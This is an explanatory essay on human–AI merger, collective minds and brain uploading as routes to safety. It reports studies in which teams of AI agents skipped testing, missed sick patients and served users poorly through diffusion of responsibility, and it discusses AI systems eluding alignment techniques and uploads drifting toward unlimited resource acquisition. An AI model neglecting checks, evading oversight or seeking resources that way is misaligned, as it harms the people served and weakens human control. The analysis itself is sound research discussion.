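GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and people can help less as AI improves. If an AI answers 99 per cent of questions correctly, a perfect human partner can raise its score by only one percentage point, while a partner who overrules it at the wrong moments can lower it by far more. Feedback also becomes scarcer, since few people can point out a superhuman AI's mistakes.

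#### Mathematics

Research mathematics now shows what people do when AI supplies most of the ideas. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. The algorithm finds the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. For decades, researchers had failed to find a method this fast that didn't rely on chance. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

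Other researchers report a larger human share. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on the related problem of finding the shortest routes through a network, says that OpenAI's models assisted with some of the proofs and with the writing. But even the person who chooses the problem may be replaceable. Scientific American describes two cryptography papers that separate groups submitted on the same day in 2026. Both proved the same result and credited the same OpenAI model with the core ideas. A member of each group had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month.

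Verification is also becoming a job for machines, since software can now check a proof line by line. Simplifying and clarifying a proof matter mainly because people want to understand the result. That is a good reason to do both, but doing them wouldn't help a mathematician with an implant outpace an AI working alone.

#### Can people stay in without slowing things down?

Defenders of merger have two good replies to the competition argument. One is that people can restrict competition. Most chess tournaments ban computers, and human chess is thriving. Governments could likewise require humans to take part in some decisions. But companies and armies have more to gain from breaking such a rule than chess players have from cheating, and a country that kept the rule would worry about countries that didn't.

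The other reply is that people don't have to improve an AI's performance to belong in the system, because the system exists to serve them. A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* notes that even in the AI period, a well-aligned AI would still need people to express their preferences and give feedback.

This answers the objection that the human part is useless. But checking every step would slow the AI down, so the person would end up like Sutskever's owner, who states their wishes and then receives a report. A better interface would make the report more detailed and the approval quicker, but if the AI kept getting faster, it would make more and more decisions between approvals.

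Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay from about the start of 2024, argues for merging anyway, because enhancing our brains is probably the only way to keep up with the many inventions that AI will bring. It also suggests that people have tacit knowledge that AI lacks, meaning skills and hunches that nobody has written down. A close link would let AI use that knowledge, but it would also let AI learn it, which would make the person less necessary.

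The essay expresses hope that people will be able to refuse to merge, but doubt that markets alone would allow it. If that doubt is justified, market competition could pressure people to accept the machine part and later reward those who do without the human part.

### AI may arrive first

Everything so far has assumed an interface that nobody knows how to build. In the 2025 interview, Sutskever estimated that AI that can learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was five to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. Brain implants are still experimental, and even if healthy people could get them soon, the implants would only let them send commands faster. Putting an AI's understanding into a brain would require discoveries, and no one can predict when those will come.

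Simpler devices, such as headbands and earphones that read brain signals, could reach healthy people much sooner, and *Humanity's Next Leap* presents them as the main hope. But the AI would remain separate from the user. Faster research on interfaces also might not make AI safer. niplav points out that people building more powerful AI could use the devices as readily as people trying to make it safe, so the two effects might cancel out unless the devices made their users wiser as well as cleverer.

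Slowing AI development would give brain interfaces time to catch up. People could instead build the AI first and have it design the interface, which might well be the quickest route, but they would then be trusting that AI with access to their brains. If it deserved that trust, they could also live safely beside it without an implant, and the main reason left for merging would be the one Sutskever gave, that they wanted to take part.

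## Could people and AIs join in one collective mind?

People and AIs already solve problems together in large networks, but nobody has joined even two human minds into one. Joining minds also wouldn't make people safe by itself, because the members of a group can share their knowledge, or even their goals, and still serve one another's interests badly. Writers use phrases like "collective mind" for a loose network of people and machines, for brains wired together, and for a crowd of copies of one uploaded person, and the argument for safety is different in each case.

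### The global brain

The loosest form of collective mind partly exists already. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, describes the global brain as the network of everyone on the planet, their computers and the links between them. It makes decisions and discovers ideas, but no person, organisation or machine controls it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, written around 2000, explains how such a network could learn. If readers often open two web pages one after the other, software strengthens the link between them, so the network comes to hold knowledge that no single reader had. A brain learns in much the same way, by strengthening the connections between neurons that fire in quick succession.

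Nick Bostrom's related idea of "collective superintelligence" is a large number of lesser minds organised so well that together they far outperform any existing thinker in many fields. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of his 2014 book, lists "networks and organizations" among his routes to superintelligence. Bostrom was describing a form of power and did not suggest it would be safe.

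Heylighen is more hopeful, and in the abstract of a 2015 talk predicts a benevolent collective intelligence, in response to fears about superintelligent robots. The FAQ argues that people are parts of the global brain, so its goals come from theirs, and it would cease to exist if they stopped using it. Like a market, it would generally supply what people collectively want. The FAQ also dismisses the fear that AI will replace people, on the grounds that a brain plus something else will always be greater than the something else alone.

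That last claim has not held up, because adding a person to an AI that is already better at a task tends to make the results worse. The comparison with a market is not very reassuring either, since markets respond to whoever has money. If AI agents came to earn and spend most of it, the market would mostly serve them. People could in theory stop the network by all leaving at once, but anyone who left alone would lose a great deal without changing anything.

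Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always been social, and that the next leap will come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, not from one giant mind. Part of their evidence is that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, produce something like a debate between several points of view. Nobody trained the models to do this, and experiments that amplified the debate indicated that it helped make them accurate.

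This is good evidence that groups can think well, but we can learn little from it about how their members fare. The voices in a model's internal debate have no separate interests, whereas people and AIs may. Evans and colleagues also give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. The system was, in effect, more intelligent than the scribe. A person in a network of AIs may be in a similar position, which is not an attractive prospect.

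Evans and colleagues propose "institutional alignment", in which roles and rules, rather than goodwill, keep AIs in check. A courtroom works because it has a judge, attorneys and a jury, whoever fills those roles, and in the same way a government's AI could audit a company's hiring software. They say people will remain in the loop. But if a role matters more than who fills it, an AI can fill it too, so the rules would have to reserve some roles for people even when an AI could do them better.

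The philosopher Susan Schneider believes that many people are already becoming nodes in a global brain. She warns that AI services from different companies may organise themselves into opaque "megasystems" that elude the usual alignment techniques (Schneider 2024). The auditors might then pass every service individually and miss that the combination was doing something nobody had chosen.

### Linking brains through an artificial cortex

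*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) discusses a much closer union. It starts from the claim, which researchers still dispute, that cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, leaves two conscious minds in one head. Sotala and Valpola reason that adding enough fibres between two people's brains could do the reverse and produce one mind. But that mind could probably concentrate on only one thing at a time.

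They therefore prefer to use an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex. It would work roughly like this:

1. An implant connects the exocortex to the brain, ideally through millions of contacts.
2. Over months or years, the brain and the exocortex learn what each other's signals mean.
3. Some memories and skills spread into the exocortex, much as new memories normally move from the hippocampus to the cortex.
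4. The exocortex learns a standard format for exchanging content, as people learn a common language.
5. Two people connect their exocortices and exchange images, sensations and ideas without putting them into words.
6. Eventually they share one store of memories, while each keeps a separate stream of attention.

The plan depends on three assumptions about the cortex: that all of it uses roughly the same learning method, that attention works by competition, and that information can move from one area to another. There is some evidence for each. When experimenters rerouted signals from young animals' eyes to the area that normally handles sound, that area developed visual representations. In the competition model, areas of the cortex represent rival interpretations of what is happening, and the interpretation with the most support from other areas wins. An exocortex could join this competition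 if it followed the same rule and had enough connections.

All this shows that the cortex can adapt to unusual inputs, but it falls far short of showing that a machine can serve as extra cortex. It also suggests that joining a person to an AI would be harder than joining two people, since today's language models don't work by this kind of competition. If engineers built an AI that could take part, the rule for settling the competition would be worrying, because a very large artificial part could give its own interpretations more support than the brain could give to any rival.

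Sotala and Valpola expect merging to create trust. Members of an ordinary group are tempted to leave the work to others, and an ally can break a promise. If two minds became one with a single set of goals, there would no longer be separate parties who could cheat each other. For example, a mind that wanted to protect Finland's economy could merge with one that wanted to protect Sweden's, and the combined mind would protect both.

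The paper describes ways a merger could go wrong. Two communists might merge and then discover that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could build a flawed mind to join a group and damage it. The paper also considers whether memories can be shared without sharing values, and either answer is a problem for merging with AI. If values come with the memories, an AI that shared its knowledge with people would also change what they wanted. If they don't, people and AIs could share all their knowledge and remain opponents.

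### What linked brains have done so far

The best-known experiment is *BrainNet* (2018), which connected three people playing a game like Tetris. Two of them, the senders, could see the falling block and decided whether the third, the receiver, should rotate it. Electrodes on the scalp picked up each decision, and the internet carried it to the receiver, who could not see the game. A magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head produced a flash of light for "rotate" and no flash for "don't". Five groups of three got about 81 per cent of the blocks right. When the experimenters corrupted one sender's signals, receivers learned to trust the other sender more.

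The researchers suggested that a server could one day link brains "on a global scale", according to MIT Technology Review. But each of their messages was a single yes or no, and the receiver had to know beforehand what a flash meant, so, as with a nod, no thought passed from one brain to another.

Speech implants have greatly improved sending since then, but receiving has barely improved. Two people with today's best implants could text each other without using their hands, but they would have to read the messages on a screen.

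The closest known case of joined brains occurred naturally in Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 who are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay signals from the senses to the cortex. Their family and doctors have reported that each twin can sense some of what the other sees or feels. Yet the twins have different tastes and personalities, and they sometimes fight. Little controlled testing has been published, so it is hard to know how much passes across the bridge. Their brains also grew together from before birth, which adults who joined later could not replicate. Still, if the reports are accurate, two people can share sensations and have separate wills.

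### A crowd of copies

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a collective that needs no new links between minds. It defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The group's owner or leader could save an upload when it was rested and working at its best, start a fresh copy from that saved state for each short task, and delete the copy when it finished. Since every copy would begin with the same loyalties, testing a few thoroughly would reveal a lot about the rest. Regular deletion would also stop their values from drifting apart.

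Some people might agree to this because they would regard being deleted and replaced by a recent copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might agree for the sake of a cause, as soldiers do. Shulman argues that competition would favour whoever agreed, because a group that could copy and delete its workers freely would be much more productive. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied the argument to other intelligent software. Developers already treat AI agents partly this way, starting many copies of one model and shutting them down when the work is done.

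The hope for safety comes from shared goals that don't change. Shulman imagines two rival nations, each governed by copies of a different upload, that want to ban a dangerous technology. They could send joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, and restoring the inspectors to an earlier state afterwards would erase any secrets they had learned. This might prevent a ruinous race between uploads.

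Shulman recognises that the same methods could maintain a permanent dictatorship, with as many loyal police as there were other residents. A superorganism might also be more willing to go to war. If retaliation would kill 90 per cent of a country's inhabitants, ordinary people would have a strong reason not to attack, but a superorganism could treat the loss as routine and make new copies. The harmony would exist only within the group, so people outside it would still face a separate and more capable party. Every copy would also share any flaw in the original person's values.

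Robin Hanson, who had favoured law over shared values for robots, doubts in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies would coordinate so well, since minds with identical values can still fail to act together. Copies that adapted to different jobs would be hard to merge again, and keeping them all alike would waste what they had learned. He thinks contracts and property rights would achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. A commenter adds that it matters which values the copies share, because copies of a person who put the individual first would each favour a different individual.

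An experiment with AI agents supports Hanson on coordination. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to split up among options to complete as many of eight jobs as possible. Groups running the model Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different number. About as many agents chose the most popular option in both cases, but those agents were spread more evenly across the groups when the numbers differed. Identical minds with identical information tend to make the same choice, which is a disadvantage when they need to make different ones.

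### When AI agents work in groups

Two larger studies measure how much worse AIs can behave together than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine that ran on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the result showed which goal the agents had sacrificed. In the basic team, a manager divided the work and eight coders each wrote one part. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

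Teams of agents using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance accuracy against popularity, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's good behaviour on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well on another.

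The main explanation seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap, but the link was weaker for the news recommender.

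Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help on the sepsis task either. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one safety lead who had the authority to change anyone's code.

Those agents at least had the same assignment. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve. They compared these teams with a single agent that acted for everyone, using 77 scenarios in which users shared something scarce. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

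| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each, able to talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Time to test code before a release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action also fell, from 66 to 10 per cent, as the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to 16.

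The clinic is the best test of whether shared knowledge is enough. In half the scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to get one of these patients a timely appointment, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 per cent of cases. Opus 5 teams did better when they could not message one another and had only the shared patient notes and calendar.

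Poor communication mattered more in the group orders. Users' requests nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but it often ordered before reading them. Forcing it to read its messages first fixed most of the failed cases. A direct link between minds might solve that problem, but it would help less when a group already has the facts and does not act on them.

### Would mixed groups behave the same way?

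Neither study included people as members, so the exact figures don't carry over to a mixed group. The agents worked together only briefly, while people in a lasting group would have reputations to protect and could remember who had let them down. Diffusion of responsibility probably does carry over, because psychologists first studied it in people, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. A mixed group might even make it worse if people assumed that the AI had checked everything while the AI, trained to follow instructions closely, kept to its assigned task.

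In *Worse Together*, a single agent that saw everyone's requests at once served users better than separate agents did. Supporters of collective minds could take some encouragement from this, since a collective mind would also see everyone's requests at once. But the users were not part of the agent. They did well because it tried to serve them all, and a collective mind is supposed to make that kind of alignment unnecessary.

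### Who governs, who can leave and who can disagree

Both studies found that putting someone in charge can help. In a collective that included AIs far more capable than people, the most effective leader would probably be an AI, and people would then depend on its goals. This would fit the biological record, in which parts that joined a larger whole lost much of their autonomy.

Good rules sometimes worked as well as a leader. In the clinic, giving every agent the same three instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, higher than the single agent's. This supports Evans and colleagues' emphasis on institutions. But the experimenters who wrote those rules already knew what counted as success. In a real collective, the members would disagree about what counts as success, and somebody would have to decide.

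The FAQ suggests a supranational body that represents all users, but doesn't explain how the body should count votes once AIs are members. AIs would soon outvote people, because an agent can multiply its votes by copying itself. Letting only people vote would solve this only if AIs accepted the result, and it would be unfair to any AIs with interests of their own.

Leaving might be difficult even if everyone had the right to. The FAQ would tolerate people who stayed outside, as societies have tolerated hermits, provided they didn't endanger those inside. But it also predicts that people and groups who don't take part will have to join to keep up, and a right to leave is of little use to someone who can't make a living outside. People with linked brains might also face a physical obstacle, since Sotala and Valpola don't know whether minds could separate safely after a long union. A person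 whose memories had moved into a shared store might have to leave them behind.

The FAQ argues that a global brain would need dissent. If everyone made the same choices, the network would be no smarter than one person, just as an ant colony would starve if no ant ever left the established trails. This is a good reason for the group to listen to different opinions, but not necessarily human ones, because AIs with different training could also supply variety. The need for dissent also doesn't give anyone the power to refuse, because the group could learn from a person's objection and still overrule it.

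Shulman's superorganism would have the most trouble with dissent, because it stays united by deleting copies before their values can change. A copy might dissent because it had become disloyal or because it had discovered that the group was making a terrible mistake. In either case, replacing the copy with its saved version would remove the dissenter and whatever it had learned.

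## Would uploaded human minds be safer than AI built from scratch?

An upload of a trustworthy person would probably start out safer than an AI whose goals nobody knew. It might become less safe once people copied it, edited it or ran it at high speed. AI is also now so far ahead that the choice may never come up. Shulman assumed working uploads when he described his superorganism, but nobody has yet made a faithful upload of even a worm. The missing knowledge includes how experience changes a brain, so it matters for safety as well as engineering.

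### How to upload a brain

Whole brain emulation would take six stages:

1. **Preserve.** Technicians fix the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place. With current methods, the person has to be dead.
2. **Scan.** Machines cut the brain into extremely thin slices and photograph them finely enough to show synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.
3. **Reconstruct the wiring.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
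4. **Infer how each cell behaves.** Researchers work out how readily each neuron fires, how strong each synapse is and how both change with experience.
5. **Simulate.** A computer updates every neuron and synapse thousands of times a second.
6. **Connect.** Other software feeds the simulated brain sights, sounds and bodily signals, and turns its output into speech or movement.

Uploading a mind would not require understanding how the brain produces thoughts. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares it to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, as long as they know the language it is written in.

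Uploading requires what Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, call scale separation, meaning that a model of the brain can leave out the finest details and still behave correctly. Engineers can predict how the light in a laser will grow or fade without following every atom, but nobody can predict a turbulent fluid without following its smallest swirls. If brains are like turbulence at every scale, uploading is infeasible.

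An upload's behavior also has to have the same causes as the original brain's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. People would want to trust an upload in situations the original person had never faced, which is where an imitation is least reliable.

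### How much detail would an upload need?

Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels of detail, from the broad functions of the brain down to quantum physics. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants thought an upload would need a level between 4 and 6. Two hoped a cruder model would do, and two thought early uploads might need level 8 or 9.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year at $1 million |
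|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires and the state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also currents, voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

The years are 2008 estimates of when $1 million would buy enough processing power. The earlier year in each range is based on the trend in supercomputers continuing, and the later one on the slower trend in ordinary computers. A project with $1 billion could start 11 to 19 years sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human uploads should be possible before the middle of this century if level 5 is enough.

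A simulated world would add little to the computing power needed. One that convinced all the senses would need several hundred trillion operations a second, tens of millions of times fewer than emulating the brain itself at level 5. A cruder world would be enough for testing, but a person who had to live in it might find it confining.

Lack of data has turned out to be a bigger obstacle to brain emulation than lack of computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues find that even the best brain models lack the measurements needed to set their parameters. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

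### What researchers have managed so far

The fruit fly has the best-mapped complex brain. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September 2026. It covers about 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date.

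The nerve cord carries commands to the muscles, so researchers can use the new map to connect a simulated brain to a virtual body. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains how simple a first simulation can be. In 2024, Philip Shiu and others built a model fly brain in which every neuron had identical electrical properties and the strength of each connection was its synapse count multiplied by a single constant. Whole-brain models of the fly have still correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond.

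In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walked and groomed itself in a virtual world. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that this fly cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its connections. After the male map came out, people also posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. The maker of one said the fly had trained on a single song and could not play others. Mineault concludes that "we have not uploaded flies", after finding that most demos with available code did not link the senses to movement through the fly's own wiring.

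Flies are also an unusually easy case. Their brains are all wired in much the same way, and the wiring determines much of what they do, whereas a mammal's cortex depends far more on learning. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in such detail is a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers have scanned a piece of human cortex about the same size, but reported fully checking only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

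The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and checking the traced neurons another $7 billion to $21 billion. Most of that expense was human labour, and AI has since cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* still puts human uploads "likely a few decades away".

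### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Researchers have had a connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986. Its nervous system has only about 300 neurons, yet nobody has faithfully emulated the whole animal. The best simulated worms can move in a lifelike way but cannot learn.

A connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons, but not how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes to arrive or how easily the receiving neuron fires. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all the existing maps, show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. Two synapses can look alike but contain different receptors. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a gel so that synapses and labelled proteins can be seen together under an ordinary microscope.

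Researchers could fill some gaps by recording a living brain's activity before mapping it. But the most anyone has recorded at once is about 80 per cent of the neurons in a young zebrafish's brain, using methods too slow to catch every spike. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a whole mammalian brain will remain extremely difficult. Anyone uploading a person would therefore have to infer most of the brain's behaviour from its structure, using rules learned in small animals.

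The hardest gap to fill is plasticity, the way connections between neurons strengthen, weaken, form and disappear with experience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, treats this as the critical uncertainty. Scientists understand fairly well how neurons respond from one millisecond to the next. Changes over hours and days are harder to study because they depend on genes, hormones, sleep and proteins. The microscopes that can show a synapse in enough detail also destroy it, so nobody can observe the same synapse before and after it changes.

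Small errors in these rules could have large effects. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, benzodiazepines interfere with memory, and changing a single building block of one enzyme measurably affects how people think. The memo concludes that a slightly wrong upload might be recognisably the same person with altered moods, learning and personality, or "effectively drunk or insane".

An upload could pass every test on its first day and become a different person within months. Trusting it with power means relying on how it will change, which an interview mostly doesn't test.

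### Why start with a person?

The main argument for uploads is that they would already have human values, so nobody would have to write those values down or understand how neurons represent them. AI developers have to train good goals into a system and then find out whether they succeeded. The makers of an upload could instead choose someone who has behaved well for decades, including under pressure.

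People could question an upload much as they question one another. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a test that an upload passes if people who knew the original person cannot tell its answers from the original's. An upload would also have familiar failings, such as vanity or exhaustion, which people have long experience of watching for.

Familiarity with humans would only help so much in telling whether an upload is lying. Hanson points out that people often give themselves away through their faces, and an upload might have much better conscious control of a simulated face. Its makers could check whether its story changes by restarting it from the same saved state and asking the same question in different circumstances. But developers can already do that with a language model, so it gives uploads no advantage.

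Supporters have suggested three ways for uploads to make AI safer. A few trusted researchers could make many uploaded copies of themselves to work on alignment at high speed. Engineers could enhance one upload gradually until it became a superintelligence that still cared about people. Or scientists could study an upload as a working example of human values and use what they learned to train AI.

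The memo questions all three. Researchers can inspect the inner workings of language models and have tested them far more than they could test a new upload. Language models have also learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and anyone who wants to know more about those values can interview people, which doesn't require destroying a brain.

The comparison somewhat understates the case for uploads. Their makers could record every simulated neuron, which no one can do with a living person, and might learn to interpret the recordings. A faithful upload would also care about what people value, whereas an AI can know exactly what people value without caring about it. This difference is the main argument that uploads would be safer, and it holds as long as the upload stays faithful.

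Enhancement would put that at risk. If a common drug can noticeably change someone's personality, making a mind many times more intelligent could change it much more. Engineers might find the effects harder to predict than those of enhancing an AI whose structure they had designed. An enhanced upload might sincerely believe that its values were unchanged, and nobody less intelligent could easily check.

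### What competition would do to uploads

Hanson has given the most detailed account of what would happen if uploads entered an ordinary market economy. In 1994 he thought uploads might well come before human-level AI, because porting a mind could be easier than designing one. He gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having copies of herself around.

Someone offers to lend an uploaded contract lawyer the money to buy a computer and a body for a copy of herself. She accepts if the copy would earn enough to repay the loan and have a life worth living. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, so she keeps making copies until competition from them pushes the wage down to the lowest she would accept. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of her, and many of the others would have lost their jobs.

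It makes little difference if most uploads refuse to copy themselves. Suppose that out of 1,000 uploads, 999 never make copies and the other one's family of copies doubles every week. After 20 weeks that family has about a million members, and the other 999 uploads make up less than 0.1 per cent of the population. The upload most willing to copy itself would have determined both the wage and the values of nearly everybody, so what the average original upload wanted would hardly matter.

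*The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book, describes a world of uploaded minds, or "ems". In the book, most ems descend from fewer than a thousand people. They typically run about a thousand times faster than a biological brain and spend most of their time working.

#### Falling wages

If uploads could be copied without limit, wages would fall towards the cost of running a copy, which is mainly computing. Biological humans need food and housing, so they could not compete at that wage for long. Hanson replies that total wealth would rise, so people who owned shares or land could stop working and still get richer. He advises people to sell part of their future wages in return for investments, and suggests that governments tax uploads to compensate those who would otherwise lose out.

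That would help people with savings, but most people's main asset is their ability to work. Compensation would depend on governments continuing to support people whose labour had lost its value, which is no more certain with uploads than with AI. Uploads do have one advantage over AI, because they would begin with friends and relatives among the people who needed the money. Hanson argues that uploads would be less likely to rebel if they lived, traded and worked among everyone else, and that treating them as property would be especially unwise.

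For now, uploads would be far too expensive to undercut anyone. The memo estimates that running one at human speed would take about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour, compared with $200 an hour for a senior professional. Even if the upload thought five times faster for the same money, the equivalent of one hour of human thinking would cost $8,000. Costs would have to fall by a factor of 40 to 200 to match the professional's rate. If they halved every two years, that would take about 11 to 15 years, and AI could take the same work long before then.

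#### Selection for willing workers

Competition would change what uploads want as well as what they earn. Investors would prefer to lend to people with what Hanson calls "extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay. An employer could alter an upload with the software equivalent of drugs, test the result and, if it didn't work, start again from the same saved state. Hanson opposes such experiments but expects somebody would try them if they were effective.

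In the long run, he expects selection to favour whichever uploads use their time and money to finance the most copies. They would give up luxuries that didn't make them more productive and would probably stop having children. This is a problem for the safety case, because a drive to acquire resources without limit is close to what people fear in a badly aligned AI. Uploads could end up with that drive even if they started with ordinary human values.

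The best reply is that a safety project wouldn't need a free market. It might run 20 uploads under strict rules that ban copying or editing them for profit. Selection has little effect in a population that small if the same people decide on every copy. But the rules would have to hold everywhere. Hanson thinks that without international agreement, some country would eventually allow copying, and that even a world government might miss hidden copies. Someone who stole one upload's file could make millions of copies and torture them into working.

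### A thousand subjective years in one calendar year

The speed that would make uploaded researchers useful would also give their values more time to change. At a thousand times human speed, an upload would experience a year in less than nine hours. If it met a human supervisor weekly, it would experience about 19 years between meetings.

For a rough idea of the risk, suppose an upload has a fixed chance p of a serious change in its values in each subjective year. Its chance of at least one such change in t subjective years is 1 − (1 − p)^t. The table shows this chance over one calendar year for uploads running at different speeds, including the 260-fold speed Hanson imagined for uploads with bodies seven millimetres tall.

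| Speed | Subjective years in a calendar year | Chance of change if p is 0.1% | Chance of change if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 times faster | 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 260 times faster | 260 | 23% | 93% |
| 1,000 times faster | 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody knows the real value of p, and it would change over time. People often become more settled as they age, but nobody has lived for even 130 years, and Hanson suggests that uploads might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or thousand years of experience. Some changes would be improvements. A thousand years ago, most societies accepted slavery, and we don't regret that their descendants rejected it. But people living at normal speed could not easily tell whether an upload had become wiser or just different.

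Restarting uploads from saved copies would give only limited protection. Suppose each copy works for five subjective years, or about 44 hours, and is then replaced by a fresh one. If p is 0.1 per cent, about one run in 200 should go wrong. But 200 runs fit into a calendar year, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is still 63 per cent. Restarting would limit a copy whose values had changed to at most 44 hours in which to do harm, provided it could not pass its new aims on to its successors.

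Restarting would also erase whatever each copy had learned but not written down. A researcher who has to relearn a difficult subject from notes every five years loses some of the advantage of living for a thousand years. More frequent restarts would further limit the damage from a bad copy but hinder the research more.

#### How fast could uploads run?

A thousandfold speed-up would need very different computers or a much simpler model of the brain. The memo's estimate assumes that a computer has to update a simulated brain every 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of the upload's time, and that all 20,000 chips must finish one update before any can begin the next. The calculations for each update take about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds per update, which leaves some time for them to communicate. At ten times human speed, they have only 10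 microseconds, which is too short even for the calculations.

The author therefore expects uploads to run at no more than about five times human speed. This limit makes value drift a smaller worry for early uploads, but it also removes much of the reason for creating them. At $40,000 an hour, one upload would cost about $350 million a year, and in that year it would do at most five years of one person's thinking. In 2026, a project with 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power could have run about 20 uploads, or at least 25,000 copies of a leading AI model.

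Engineers might reduce the computing power an upload needs by training a smaller neural network to copy its behaviour, a process called distillation. The copy might match the upload well over a few seconds, but people would want to trust it for years. To collect training examples that long, engineers might have to run the upload through years of experience, which would be slow and could wrong the simulated person. The copy could also end up like the language model trained on a diary, which answers familiar questions correctly but may not do so for new ones.

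### Which would arrive first?

Uploads can make the arrival of powerful AI safer only if they exist early enough to help. If they came first, some of the world's most capable minds would be human when others built the first superhuman AI, and they might manage it better than we could. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* raised the objection that relying on this would put humanity through two dangerous transitions, first to uploads and then to AI.

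Hurrying to develop uploading might also teach neuroscientists enough about how the cortex works for engineers to build AI that learns like a brain, long before anyone can copy a particular person. This AI would not have anyone's memories or affections, so it would lack what makes an upload seem safe. Sandberg and Bostrom list AI among the fields that could use partial results from brain emulation.

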